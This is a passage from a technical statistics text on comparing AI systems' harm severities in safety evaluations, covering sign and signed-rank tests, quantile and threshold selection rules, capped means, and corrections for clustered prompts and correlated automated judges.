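A stricter sign test can also protect the system with the lowest mean on a five-point scale. If severities are whole numbers from 1 to 5, a system scores at least 1 point worse than its rival on each loss and at most 4 points better on each win. The system with the lowest mean can therefore lose at most four times as often as it wins, or on at most 80% of discordant prompts. An evaluator can test whether a system's loss rate exceeds 80% instead of 50%. In a comparison of five systems, eliminating one that loses every discordant prompt to a rival then requires 20 such prompts instead of seven. The method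 cannot work for unlimited severities, since a single win could then outweigh any number of losses.

Without such conditions, the system that wins on most prompts can have the higher mean severity, as in the earlier example in which A wins 999 prompts out of 1,000. This can happen even when the two distributions are similar. In the earlier example where the dominant system, B, loses on two prompts out of three, the severities of A and B, divided by 10, are (1, 1.9), (2, 2.9) and (3, 0.9). B's mean is 0.1 lower on this scale.

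If the three prompts are equally common and an evaluator compares only these two systems on 100 random draws, the sign test eliminates B about 96% of the time. Eliminating B is correct if systems are ranked by pairwise wins, but wrong by every measure that respects stochastic dominance. The two distributions have exactly the same shape, so pairwise comparisons can eliminate the safer system even when the separate distributions differ only by a shift. The errors must also be exchangeable within each prompt.

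The reversal comes from how the severities are paired. If A's and B's severities were independent, the dominant system would win at least as often as it lost. Older rank methods often assume both independence and dominance. *Nonparametric Ranking Procedures for Comparison with a Control* (Rizvi, Sobel and Woodworth, 1968) gives a rule for selecting every population whose chosen quantile is at least as good as a control's. The rule assumes independent samples and a form of stochastic ordering relative to the control. The paper shows that, without the ordering, the guaranteed probability of a correct selection among five populations is below 0.65^5, or about 12%. The sign-test set needs neither assumption, because the pairs define its target.

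### What the signed-rank test adds

The sign test ignores the size of each loss difference. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test partly uses it, ranking the differences by absolute size, smallest first, and adding up the ranks of the losses. With T discordant prompts and differences symmetric about zero, this sum has mean T(T + 1)/4 and variance T(T + 1)(2T + 1)/24. In large samples with normally distributed differences, the sign test needs about 50% more prompts to match the Wilcoxon test's power.

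Suppose a system loses nine prompts by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, and wins the tenth by 10,000. The table compares one-sided p-values from three tests. The sign-flip test, which *evalci* also offers, compares the average difference with the averages obtained by randomly reversing the differences' signs.

| Test | Information used | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | direction | 0.011 |
| Signed-rank test | direction and order of sizes | 0.042 |
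| Sign-flip test | direction and actual sizes | 0.501 |

At the threshold of 0.0125, only the sign test eliminates the system. The signed-rank test gives the system's only win, by 10,000, the highest rank, 10, but would give a win by 10 the same rank. The sign-flip test's result depends almost entirely on the prompt where the system won.

The signed-rank test needs symmetric differences because, without symmetry, the ranking of differences by size can look like evidence of more losses. Suppose a system wins 50 prompts by about 1 and loses 50 by about 2. It ties its rival on pairwise wins, but its losses occupy ranks 51 to 100. Those ranks sum to 3,775 instead of the expected 2,525, an excess of 4.3 standard deviations. If the population splits this way, the test drops a safest system in nearly every evaluation of this size. An evaluator who cares about means might welcome this result, since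 the dropped system does have the higher mean. But the signed-rank test does not reliably detect higher means. In the 999-prompt example, it also rejects the system with the lower mean, because one very large difference can receive only one high rank.

Diebold and Lopez explain that when loss differences are symmetric, a zero median is also a zero mean, so the signed-rank test and the test of average losses have the same null hypothesis. They add that the differences are symmetric if the two loss distributions are the same up to a shift. That is true for independent losses but not always for paired ones. The three-prompt example is a counterexample, because its differences, A minus B, are −0.9, −0.9 and 2.1, which are not symmetric around any value. Symmetry is least plausible when one system refuses dangerous requests and another occasionally complies, because all the large differences then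 have the same sign.

The signed-rank test also depends on the spacing of the severity scale. Suppose a system scores 3 and its rival 1 on one prompt, and they score 100 and 90 on another. The second difference is larger on the original scale (10 versus 2) but smaller after taking base-10 logarithms (0.05 versus 0.48). If the scores provide only an order, an evaluator cannot justify choosing one scale over the other, but the sign test gives the same result on both.

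### The case for and against an ordinal target

Pairwise wins measure which of two systems is more likely to give the less harmful response to a random prompt. This requires only a judgment of which response is worse. Averages also require a scale with meaningful spacing, which severity scores rarely have. Without one, an exact statement about order may be more defensible than an approximate one about averages.

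An obvious objection to the sign test is that it counts a slightly ruder reply and a working recipe for a nerve agent equally, as one loss each. Diebold and Lopez make a milder version of this objection to a different rank test for forecasts, noting that it discards the size of the differences when users often want to know how much better one forecast is. In safety evaluation, the size can be the main concern. In the 999-prompt example, collecting more prompts makes the sign test more certain to eliminate the system without the catastrophe.

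Pairwise wins are most suitable for comparing systems whose failures are similar in kind, such as versions of a customer-service assistant that sometimes give rude or misleading answers. They are a poor sole criterion for releasing a system that could help someone cause mass casualties. The evaluator can at least read the prompts on which an eliminated system beat its rival. If the eliminated system had nine losses and one win, there is only one such prompt to read, but reading it will not reveal a catastrophic failure that the sample missed.

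## Selecting by threshold, quantile or capped harm

Pairwise wins don't measure how large a difference is, and one score can outweigh all the others in an average. As a compromise, an evaluator can measure how often harm exceeds a stated level, how severe it is at a chosen quantile, or how severe it is on average when every score above a cap is replaced by the cap. All three targets are finite even when the mean severity is infinite. The average over the worst tail has the same weaknesses as the mean.

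### Harm above a threshold

To compare systems by threshold, the evaluator picks a severity level and records only whether each response exceeds it. The scores are now zeros and ones, so the sign-test set applies and each comparison is McNemar's exact test.

A threshold can keep the test from eliminating the safer system when the sample misses a disaster. In the earlier rare-disaster example, A scores 100,000 on one prompt in 10,000 and 1 on the rest, while B always scores 2. A comparison of averages eliminates B, the safer system, whenever the sample misses the disaster. With a threshold of 1,000, both systems score zero in such samples, so the test retains both without showing which is safer.

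The exact test is conservative. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found that its error rate at a nominal 5% averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7% across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts half the probability of the observed result from the one-sided p-value. Its error rate averaged 3.5% and stayed below 5% in every scenario, although no theorem guarantees this. When the two failure rates differed by 15 percentage points, the exact test needed about 113 pairs for 80% power and the mid-p test about 104.

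The mid-p test is riskier at the stricter levels that a model confidence set uses. With five systems and a p-value threshold of 0.0125, it eliminates a system that loses all six of its discordant prompts, because the mid-p-value is 0.0078. But an evenly matched system has a 1.6% chance of losing all six, which is above the permitted 1.25%. An evaluator who wants the guarantee should keep the exact test.

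*Scam2Prompt* (2025), which checks whether language models write malicious code, applies McNemar's test to every pair of models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 307 prompts, and GPT-5 was the one that wrote malicious code on 216 of them. Gemini's lead over each of the other five models was at least as significant. If the prompts were independent draws, a 95% sign-test set would contain only Gemini 2.5 Pro. This would certify that Gemini writes malicious code least often on prompts of this kind, but the test counts a mildly harmful program the same as a devastating one.

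The treatment of safeguards also matters. *Scam2Prompt* reports one analysis with the models' content filters in place and another restricted to the 637 of 1,377 prompts that every model completed. The first analysis compares whole systems, including their safeguards. The second covers fewer than half the prompts, and a filter on any one model can remove a prompt for all of them.

Whoever is responsible for releasing the system has to choose the threshold, preferably before seeing any scores. Statistical methods cannot determine whether a 3 on a five-point scale is tolerable. An evaluator who wants to try all four possible thresholds on that scale can divide α by four. With five systems, eliminating one then takes nine discordant prompts, all against it, instead of seven.

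High thresholds come closer to the harms that matter most but leave less data. If severity has a tail exponent of 1.5, raising the threshold tenfold makes exceedances about 32 times rarer, so the evaluator needs about 32 times as many prompts to observe the same number. Sanchez and Higle (1992), in *Observational Studies of Rare Events*, faced a similar shortage of data when they adapted subset selection to urban traffic hazards, where incidence rates were virtually zero. Their lower bound on the probability of a correct selection could be quite conservative.

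### Quantiles and the rule of Rizvi and Sobel

A threshold measures the share of responses above a fixed severity, while a quantile measures the severity at a fixed share of responses. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) defines the β-quantile as the lowest level l for which the chance of a loss at or below l is at least β. A certificate for the 95th percentile would be a claim that the retained set contains the system with the lowest 95th-percentile loss. It would not account for how bad the worst 5% of responses are beyond that level.

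Rizvi and Sobel (1967), in *Nonparametric Procedures for Selecting A Subset Containing the Population with the Largest α-Quantile*, gave a shortlist rule for this problem that works without knowing the shape of the distributions. Safety evaluation needs the version for the smallest quantile, which van Eeden (2010), in *Rizvi-Sobel Subset Selection with Unequal Sample Sizes*, sets out in corrected form. With n prompts per system, the steps are:

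1. Sort each system's severities from lowest to highest.
2. Let r be the whole-number part of (n + 1)β. The r-th severity estimates the β-quantile.
3. Retain a system if its r-th severity is no higher than the (r + c)-th severity of every rival.

The margin c is measured in places in the sorted list, not in units of harm. With ten systems, 500 prompts each and the 95th percentile as the target, r is 475 and a 95% guarantee needs c = 15. A system stays if its 475th-lowest severity is no higher than every rival's 490th-lowest, so the rule roughly compares its 95th percentile with their 98th.

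Under the rule's conditions, a complete tie is the worst case for retaining the safest system. Pooled ranks failed because this was not always true for them. Here, each sorted list contains only one system's scores, so making a rival more harmful raises that rival's list without changing the safest system's. In a complete tie, the chance of retaining a given system depends only on n, r, c and the number of systems, so the evaluator can calculate c without knowing anything about the tails.

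However, the guarantee requires continuous distributions, which excludes five-point scales and data with many zeros. It also requires one system to stochastically dominate all the others. That system then has the lowest severity at every quantile, so the choice of quantile affects how easily the rule finds the safest system but not which system is safest. The guarantee no longer holds if the distributions cross. This happens when one system has rare catastrophes and its rival has frequent minor failures, which is when an evaluator would want a high quantile.

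Rizvi and Sobel also require every observation to be independent, including those from different systems, whereas AI systems usually answer the same prompts. If one of two tied systems is above its median exactly when the other is below, coverage for the median falls from 95% to about 88% in large samples. The loss is much smaller in the tail. If two tied systems never give their worst 5% of responses on the same prompts, coverage for the 95th percentile falls only to about 94.5%. If systems tend to fail together, the rule retains more systems than it needs to, because it doesn't use the pairing of responses by prompt.

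The quantile rule does have an advantage when systems differ only near the chosen quantile, because a small difference there hardly changes a rank sum or a mean. Rizvi and colleagues studied a version of the rule that selects populations by comparing them with a control. Rules that use rank sums or sample means needed sample sizes proportional to the square of the quantile rule's to reject slightly inferior populations equally reliably.

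### Lumber standards

The rule has attracted practical interest in lumber grading. *Subset Selection*, a University of British Columbia report by van Eeden and Zidek (2011), describes ASTM D 1990, a standard that lets producers market several populations of lumber as one group. Producers must identify the "controlling species", a subset that determines the strength engineers may assume for the whole group. This value is meant to be conservative enough to remain safe if some species later leave the group.

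The standard uses combinations of tests to identify this subset, including the Kruskal–Wallis test, which uses pooled ranks. The combination depends on whether the strength value comes from the median or the 5th percentile. After long use the standard produced unexpected results, and van Eeden and Zidek looked for an alternative. They extended Rizvi and Sobel's rule to unequal sample sizes and recommended it, but cautioned that its assumptions need checking in each application.

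Lumber is dangerous when it is weak, so the 5th percentile of strength corresponds to the 95th percentile of severity. Van Eeden and Zidek found the median much easier to work with than the 5th percentile. In one comparison of two populations, they set the margin to a fifth of the quantile level for both quantiles and calculated approximate lower bounds on the chance of retaining the best population.

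| Total sample | 5th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 96% |
| 300 | 72% | 100% |
| 600 | 79% | 100% |

A wider margin raises these probabilities but retains more populations. In lumber, a published standard fixes the quantile before anyone tests a board. AI evaluation would need a similarly authoritative standard, because a developer who could choose the quantile after testing might pick one just below the point where its system starts to fail.

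### How far out a quantile can go

Estimating extreme quantiles requires large samples whatever the method. Suppose an evaluator wants an upper bound on a system's 99.9th percentile of severity and assumes nothing about the distribution. The natural candidate is the highest severity among the responses to n independent prompts. It falls below the 99.9th percentile only if every response does, which has probability at most 0.999^n. Reducing this to 5% takes ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) prompts, or 2,995 after rounding up.

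Engineers use the same formula for other hazards. PNNL's *Nonparametric (Distribution-Free) Tolerance Limits* applies it to measurements that help decide whether people can reoccupy a decontaminated building. OpenTURNS's *Estimation of a quantile by Wilks’ method* requires 59 computer simulations to bound the 95th percentile with the highest result, or 93 to bound it with the second-highest. The National Academies' *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012) notes that a smaller sample may give no valid bound. The highest of 500 severities is an upper bound on the 99.9th percentile with only 39% confidence.

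Rizvi and Sobel's rule has a similar limit. The widest possible margin compares a system's r-th severity with each rival's highest one. For two systems with n prompts each, van Eeden's formula puts the resulting ceiling on the guarantee at

1 − n!(n + r − 1)! / [(r − 1)!(2n)!].

With 500 prompts and the 99.9th percentile, r is 500 and the ceiling is 50%, which is no better than keeping one system at random. The table gives the smallest sample sizes that allow 95% confidence.

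| Percentile | Upper bound for one system | Rule with two systems | Rule with ten systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 59 | 80 | 140 |
| 99th | 299 | 400 | 700 |
| 99.9th | 2,995 | 4,000 | 7,000 |

The last two columns give the number of prompts per system. At these minimum sizes the rule can eliminate very little, because it eliminates a system only if that system's r-th severity is worse than some rival's worst severity.

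An evaluator can avoid the dominance condition by computing lower and upper confidence bounds on each system's quantile, and eliminating a system only if its lower bound exceeds a rival's upper bound. With ten systems and a total error probability of 5%, each bound can have an error probability of 0.5%. This method works even if distributions cross, scores tie or systems share prompts, but it needs at least 5,296 prompts for the 99.9th percentile. With that many prompts, it eliminates a system only if at least 13 of its responses are more severe than a rival's worst response.

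### Capped severity

A cap replaces every severity above a limit C with C. The capped mean always exists, and the evaluator can use methods for bounded scores. Hande's *Contributions to nonparametric selection and ranking procedures* derives subset selection rules for populations ordered by the mean of any known bounded function. These rules cover both capped severities and threshold indicators.

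Capping changes the definition of safest rather than estimating the original mean, and the choice of cap can decide which system counts as safer. In the rare-disaster example, A's capped mean is 0.9999 + C/10,000 for any cap C between 1 and 100,000, which exceeds B's mean of 2 only if C is above 10,001. With a cap of 10,000, A counts as safer, although its disaster still scores 5,000 times as much as B's ordinary response.

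A certificate with a cap of 100 deaths would therefore treat an incident that kills 100 people and one that kills a million as equally bad. Only someone entitled to make that judgment should set the cap, and they should not choose a low one just because it makes the statistical analysis easier.

### Checking results as they arrive

Bounded scores also let an evaluator inspect the results after every prompt. Repeating an ordinary 5% test after each new prompt will eventually reject even an exact tie. The sequential model confidence sets of Arnold and colleagues avoid this problem by using the betting method described earlier, in which the evidence against a system is strong enough once the winnings reach 20 times the stake.

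For threshold scores, the sequential method needs moderately more evidence to eliminate a system than the sign-test set at a fixed sample size. Each loss difference is −1, 0 or 1, and the largest bet the method allows multiplies the winnings by 1.5 when the system loses a prompt to a rival and by 0.5 when it wins one. Suppose one of five systems ties with three rivals on every prompt and loses every discordant prompt to the fourth. For pointwise coverage, the sequential method eliminates the system after 11 such losses, compared with seven for the sign-test set.

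When severities are capped, a higher cap means that more prompts are needed to eliminate a worse system. Suppose severities run from 0 to C and one system is worse than its rival by exactly 1 on every prompt. With the largest allowed bets, the winnings reach 20 after 26 prompts if C is 4, 601 if C is 100, and almost 60,000 if C is 10,000. This slow growth is useful when disasters are rare. In the rare-disaster example with a cap of 100,000, 1,000 prompts without a disaster increase the winnings against B by only 0.5%, so the method doesn't eliminate the safer system.

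The boundedness condition depends on what "best" means over time, and Arnold and colleagues distinguish three versions.

| Best system | Limit on loss differences | Can there be no best system? |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss on every prompt | known before each prompt, and may vary | yes |
| Lowest average expected loss at every stage so far | one fixed limit | yes |
| Lowest average expected loss up to now | one fixed limit | no |

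Expected losses here are conditional on the earlier results. The last version lets the best system change, so a system that has left the retained set can return. Arnold and colleagues applied it to nine methods of forecasting wind gusts at 166 German weather stations. At 55 stations, some methods dropped out and later became competitive again, after updates to the underlying weather model changed its errors. A developer who updates an AI system during an evaluation could cause similar reversals.

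If the limit varies between prompts, an evaluator can divide each loss difference by its own limit so that all the differences share the same limit. Arnold and colleagues warn that this may change which system is best, because every observation then has the same maximum influence. For example, if the limit is 5 for a prompt that invites rudeness and 10,000 for one that asks for a weapon, rescaling makes the worst possible rudeness count as much as the worst possible help with the weapon.

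### Why tail averages still need a finite mean

Unlike a quantile, the tail average does count how bad the worst responses are. If Q(p) is the p-quantile of severity, the tail average beyond level β, which *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) writes as β-CVaR, is

T(β) = [1/(1 − β)] ∫ Q(p) dp, with p running from β to 1.

The tail average T(β) is the ordinary mean at β = 0 and the average over the worst 5% of responses at β = 0.95. For severities that cannot be negative, the mean equals β times the average of the milder responses plus (1 − β)T(β). The milder responses cannot average more than the quantile Q(β), so the mean is infinite exactly when the tail average is. For a power law with tail exponent a above 1, T(β) is a/(a − 1) times Q(β), which is three times the quantile at a = 1.5 and 11 times at a = 1.1. For a of 1 or less, the tail average is infinite.

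A disaster missing from the sample distorts the tail average just as it distorts the mean. In the rare-disaster example, A's true average over the worst 5% is about 201. With 1,000 prompts, the evaluator estimates this average from only the worst 50. About 90% of such samples contain no disaster and give an estimate of 1, while a sample with one disaster gives about 2,001. The impossibility theorem for means also applies to the tail average, because altering a tiny share of prompts can move it, like the mean, by any amount.

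Existing methods for language models still have this difficulty. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) estimates the tail average from the sorted losses and treats the estimate's error as approximately normal in large samples. For losses with a power-law tail, that approximation fails when the tail exponent is below 2, as it does for the mean.

*Quantile Risk Control* (2022) instead uses the sorted losses to bound the whole loss distribution, then derives bounds on quantiles and tail averages from that bound. But a sample of 1,000 prompts is too small to rule out, at 95% confidence, that 0.3% of responses are worse than the worst one observed. If scores have no maximum, those responses could be arbitrarily severe, so the upper bound on the tail average is infinite. If the maximum is 100,000, they alone could add about 6,000 to the average over the worst 5%.

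A certificate for the tail average would mean that the retained set contains the system whose worst 5% of responses do the least harm on average. It would ignore the other 95% of responses, and the choice of 5% rather than 1% needs justification. If severity has no natural maximum, the evaluator must also cap it for the certificate to be valid. Averaging over only the worst 5% then makes the result up to 20 times as sensitive as the capped mean to rare prompts that reach the cap.

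## Dependence between prompts

The exact guarantee for pairwise wins requires independently drawn prompts, and safety benchmarks rarely provide them. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that benchmark authors tend to write a modest number of templates and paraphrase each one. A system that fails on one paraphrase will probably fail on the others. Five hundred such prompts therefore contain less information than 500 unrelated ones, and a test that ignores this dependence eliminates safe systems too often.

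### Systems, prompts and repeated responses

Dependence between systems on the same prompt makes them easier to compare, because subtracting one severity from another removes the danger they share. A correction for clustering can be wrong if it ignores this. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, four models answered 120 prompts five times each. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to only 407 independent ones for estimating an overall rate. The same correlation made comparisons between the models more precise, because every model had answered every prompt.

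Dependence between prompts harms a comparison of two systems when an advantage for one system on one prompt makes an advantage for it on another more likely. The relevant correlation is therefore between loss differences, or between wins and losses. If 20 paraphrases are all equally dangerous to both systems, their severities are highly correlated but their loss differences need not be.

Repeated responses to one prompt reduce the noise in that prompt's score but give no information about other prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average over n prompts, with K responses to each, into two parts:

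(V + S/K)/n.

Here V is the variance of the expected score from prompt to prompt, and S is the average variance among responses to the same prompt. In Miller's example with yes-or-no scores, V is 1/12 and S is 1/6. Taking four responses per prompt instead of one halves the variance of the mean score, but taking more responses can never cut it by more than two-thirds. An evaluator who counted all nK responses as independent would wrongly expect the variance to fall towards zero as K grows.

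Kaur describes a test in which Anthropic sampled five responses from Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the failure rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, is unknown because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

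### What clustering costs

If prompts come in clusters of m and any two results in a cluster have correlation ρ, the variance of an average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent prompts. This factor is the design effect, and dividing the number of prompts by it gives the effective sample size.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 templates with 20 paraphrases each, and the within-cluster correlation is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 2,000 prompts carry as much information as about 299 independent prompts. Adding more paraphrases per template would help little, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 100/0.3, or about 333.

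Ranks do not correct for dependence between prompts. They limit the influence of any single prompt, but a cluster of 20 prompts whose results move together still counts as 20 wins or 20 losses. With five systems, the sign test should eliminate an evenly matched system at most 1.25% of the time in each comparison. If wins and losses have a within-cluster correlation of 0.3, the rate rises to about 19%. Cai (2021), in *Some Finite Sample Properties of the Sign Test*, proved that the test rejects a true hypothesis too often when normally distributed observations are all equally and positively correlated, and even when only two of them are correlated.

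Dependence is most extreme when all paraphrases of a prompt give the same result. Suppose 10 templates are each paraphrased 20 times in this way, and system A beats system B on eight templates. A then wins on 160 of the 200 prompts, for which the sign test gives a p-value of about 2 × 10^(−18). But there are only 10 independent results, so the correct one-sided p-value is 0.055, and B stays in the set. If the two systems were equally safe, the test on all 200 prompts would eliminate B whenever it lost on six or more templates, which would happen 38% of the time.

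When clusters differ in size, the average size can give a poor estimate of the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calls the average a reasonable approximation. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, instead uses the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the number of prompts, which gives large clusters more weight. Suppose one template has 110 paraphrases and nine others have 10 each. The average size is 20, but Noonan's formula gives 65. At a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is then 20.2 instead of 6.7, and the 200 prompts carry about as much information as 10 independent ones.

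The effective sample size also depends on how "safest" is defined. In one collection of documents, Noonan found that about 1,000 rows gave as much information as 217 independent ones for estimating the median, but 621 for the 95th percentile. For a threshold or quantile, the effective sample size depends on how strongly results in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the cutoff, which the correlation between scores can miss entirely. Suppose prompts come in pairs, with severities spread evenly from 0 to 1. In half the pairs the two severities are equal, and in the rest they add up to 1. The severities are then uncorrelated, yet both exceed 0.9 in 5% of pairs, compared with 1% if they were independent. If a severity above 0.9 counts as a failure, the variance of the measured failure rate is 44% higher than it would be with independent prompts.

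### Corrections for clustering

Cluster-robust standard errors, which Miller recommends for language-model evaluations, let results within a cluster depend on one another in any way. For each cluster c, the evaluator takes every loss difference minus the overall average and adds these deviations to get a total T(c). The standard error of the average loss difference over n prompts and G clusters is

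√[T(1)² + … + T(G)²] / n.

Deviations within a cluster partly cancel if they are unrelated and accumulate if they are in the same direction. To apply the formula to pairwise wins, the evaluator replaces each loss difference with 1 for a loss, 0 for a tie and −1 for a win. With raw severities, the correction accounts for clustering but not for infinite variance.

The clusters must be independent and numerous. *GYROval* (2026), citing earlier work by Cameron and Miller, gives a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters, and error rates of 8% to 12% for nominal 5% tests with 11 to 20 clusters. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (Lindon, 2026) shows that when all clusters have the same design, the cluster-robust test is equivalent to a test on one summary per cluster, with G − 1 degrees of freedom for G clusters. A benchmark of 100 templates with 20 paraphrases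 each therefore has 99 degrees of freedom, not 1,999. Lindon also provides a large-sample method for checking results as they arrive, but only after each complete cluster.

An evaluator can instead bootstrap whole clusters, resampling each template together with all its paraphrases and every system's scores on them. This cluster bootstrap could replace the block bootstrap in the procedure of Hansen and colleagues. It also requires many clusters and, when systems are compared by their means, a finite variance.

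The block bootstrap is unsuitable because it was made for time series, where neighbouring rows are related and the original theorem can require dependence to fade with distance. Prompts have no such order. In the example with 2,000 prompts, if the rows are sorted by template, a block bootstrap with blocks of 45 rows (about the square root of 2,000) gives about 5.7 times the variance for independent prompts. The correct figure is 6.7 times. If the rows are shuffled, it gives about the same variance as for independent prompts, although the data are the same.

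When there are few templates, the evaluator can keep the pairwise guarantee exact by picking one prompt at random from each and applying the sign test to those prompts. This requires only that the templates be independent draws, but it wastes data when results within a template are moderately correlated. In the example with 100 templates, the test uses 100 prompts, while the full table carries as much information as about 299 independent prompts.

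Canay, Romano and Shaikh (2017), in *Randomization Tests under an Approximate Symmetry Assumption*, justify a test that uses all the prompts and can work with few clusters:

1. Average the loss differences within each cluster.
2. Calculate a test statistic, such as the mean of the cluster averages.
3. Recalculate it for every way of reversing the signs of the cluster averages. Ten clusters give 2^10 = 1,024 combinations.
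4. The p-value is the share of combinations whose statistic is at least as large as the original.

Suppose B is worse than A by 3 on eight templates and better by 1 on two. Four of the 1,024 sign combinations give a mean at least as high as the observed one, so the one-sided p-value is 0.004, compared with 0.055 for the sign test. If B is better by 10 on those two templates instead, the p-value becomes 0.42. Because the test is sensitive to the size of the differences, it is also vulnerable to extreme severities. An evaluator can avoid this by flipping the sign of each cluster's margin, which is its share of losses minus its share of wins.

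The test is exact if the cluster averages are independent and symmetric around zero when the systems tie. Canay and colleagues show that it is also approximately valid for a fixed number of large clusters if each average is roughly normal and centred on the same true value, even if the variances differ between clusters. Unlike Ibragimov and Müller's t-test on group averages, this test works at any significance level and does not become overly conservative when variances differ. But with only a few clusters, the p-value cannot be very small. Eliminating one of five systems at the 0.0125 threshold takes at least seven clusters, with averages that all have the same sign.

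### How one vote per cluster changes "safest"

The true margin probably differs between templates, since one trick may defeat A while another defeats B. Adding paraphrases makes the estimate of each template's margin more precise but does not make the margins symmetric around zero.

Suppose B loses to A on two-thirds of the prompts in three-quarters of all templates, and wins every prompt in the remaining quarter. B then loses half of all prompts, so the two systems tie overall. The evaluator draws 10 templates at random, each with 30 paraphrases, and uses the threshold of 0.0125. In each template, B either loses exactly 20 paraphrases and wins 10, or wins all 30.

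| Test | Chance of eliminating B |
|---|---|
| Sign test on all 300 prompts | 24% |
| Sign test on the majority result in each template | 24% |
| Sign-flip test on the margin in each template | 5.6% |
| Sign test on one random prompt per template | 1.1% |

Only the last test keeps the nominal error rate for a tie over prompts. Using majority results can be reasonable, but it changes the definition of the safest system to the one that wins on most templates, and B loses on three-quarters of them.

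Cluster sizes can change which system counts as safer even without a majority vote. In the benchmark with one template of 110 paraphrases and nine of 10, suppose A has the lower severity on every prompt in the nine small clusters and B on every prompt in the large one. B then has the lower severity on 110 of the 200 prompts, but A does in nine of the ten clusters. Picking one prompt from each cluster gives all templates equal weight, so A becomes the safer system.

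*Inference on the marginal distribution of clustered data with informative cluster size* (Nevalainen, Datta and Oja, 2018) studies cases where a cluster's size is related to its results. In dental research, for example, people with fewer teeth tend to have worse remaining teeth, so pooling all teeth gives too much weight to healthier mouths. A red team that writes more variants of its successful attacks would create a similar problem. *Wilcoxon Rank-Based Tests for Clustered Data with R Package clusrank* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2017) describes an R package that includes two signed-rank tests for clustered data. The first flips the signs of whole clusters and assumes that cluster size is unrelated to the results. The second concerns a random pair from a random cluster and allows size to be related to the results, but it relies on a large number of clusters.

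Equal weight per template is often easier to defend, because the number of paraphrases usually reflects how the benchmark was built rather than how often people make such requests. If the evaluator has good usage data, weighting by frequency makes more sense. The evaluator should choose the weights before seeing the scores.

### Clustering in language-model benchmarks

Miller computed ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. In two of them, groups of questions share a passage, and the third, MGSM, contains the same mathematics questions in several languages. The squared ratio of the clustered to the ordinary standard error is the design effect, which gives the approximate effective sample sizes in the last column.

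| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,890 |

These figures apply to one model's average score. The effect on a comparison of two models could be smaller, because difficulty that affects both models equally cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

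Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, looked for related prompts without knowing the clusters in advance. They compared each prompt's pattern of results across 8 to 14 models on four benchmarks, then shuffled each model's results separately and checked whether the real patterns were more alike than the shuffled ones. They found evidence of greater similarity on all four benchmarks, though some individual tests were not significant. However, shuffling each model separately also removes the tendency of the same prompts to be hard for different models, so independent prompts of varying difficulty could produce the same finding.

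Ailem and colleagues also changed the weights of the prompts, which shifted scores by up to 10% and moved some models by as many as five places in the ranking. About half of the random weightings reversed the top two models on ANLI, a test of logical inference, but there were almost no reversals on a news-summarization benchmark. Reweighting changes the population of prompts, so a wider confidence set would not correct for these shifts.

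More recent measurements vary widely. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) generates questions about industrial maintenance from a set of rules, with about 45 questions per rule. Results within a rule had an average correlation of 0.896, so the benchmark was equivalent to only 127 to 133 independent questions. None of the four closest pairs of leading models differed significantly at the 5% level when tested by rule, and testing by question made the p-values about three times too small. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that clustering had almost no effect on variance in human preference data from Arena, where prompts rarely repeat. The median ratio of clustered to ordinary variance was 1.000.

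None of these figures measures clustering in severity scores for dangerous requests. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on frontier models, and none reported the dependence needed to interpret its results. An evaluator therefore cannot assume a typical correlation and has to estimate the correlation from the benchmark in use.

### Shared automated judges

An automated judge can make results dependent even when the prompts are unrelated. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three language models each accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches, shuffling the order every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection but 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. All three judges were also stricter in some batches than in others.

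Li and Ding therefore resample whole batches. If a judge scores several prompts together in a safety evaluation, each batch is also a cluster. Splitting a template's paraphrases between batches can make those batches dependent, so the evaluator should keep the paraphrases together or score every response in a separate conversation. Li and Ding show that even with shuffling, average acceptance rates can misidentify the better of two groups of items, however many batches the judge scores. The same error can occur when comparing two systems' responses over many prompts.

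Judges' errors can also concentrate on particular criteria. In an example from *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), five of 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of a judge's 85 errors. Prompts scored against the same faulty line will tend to have similar scoring errors.

Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies were more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, one set of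 responses looked significantly better only because the test treated each judge's vote as a separate observation. Combining the votes into one score per response before testing avoids this error.

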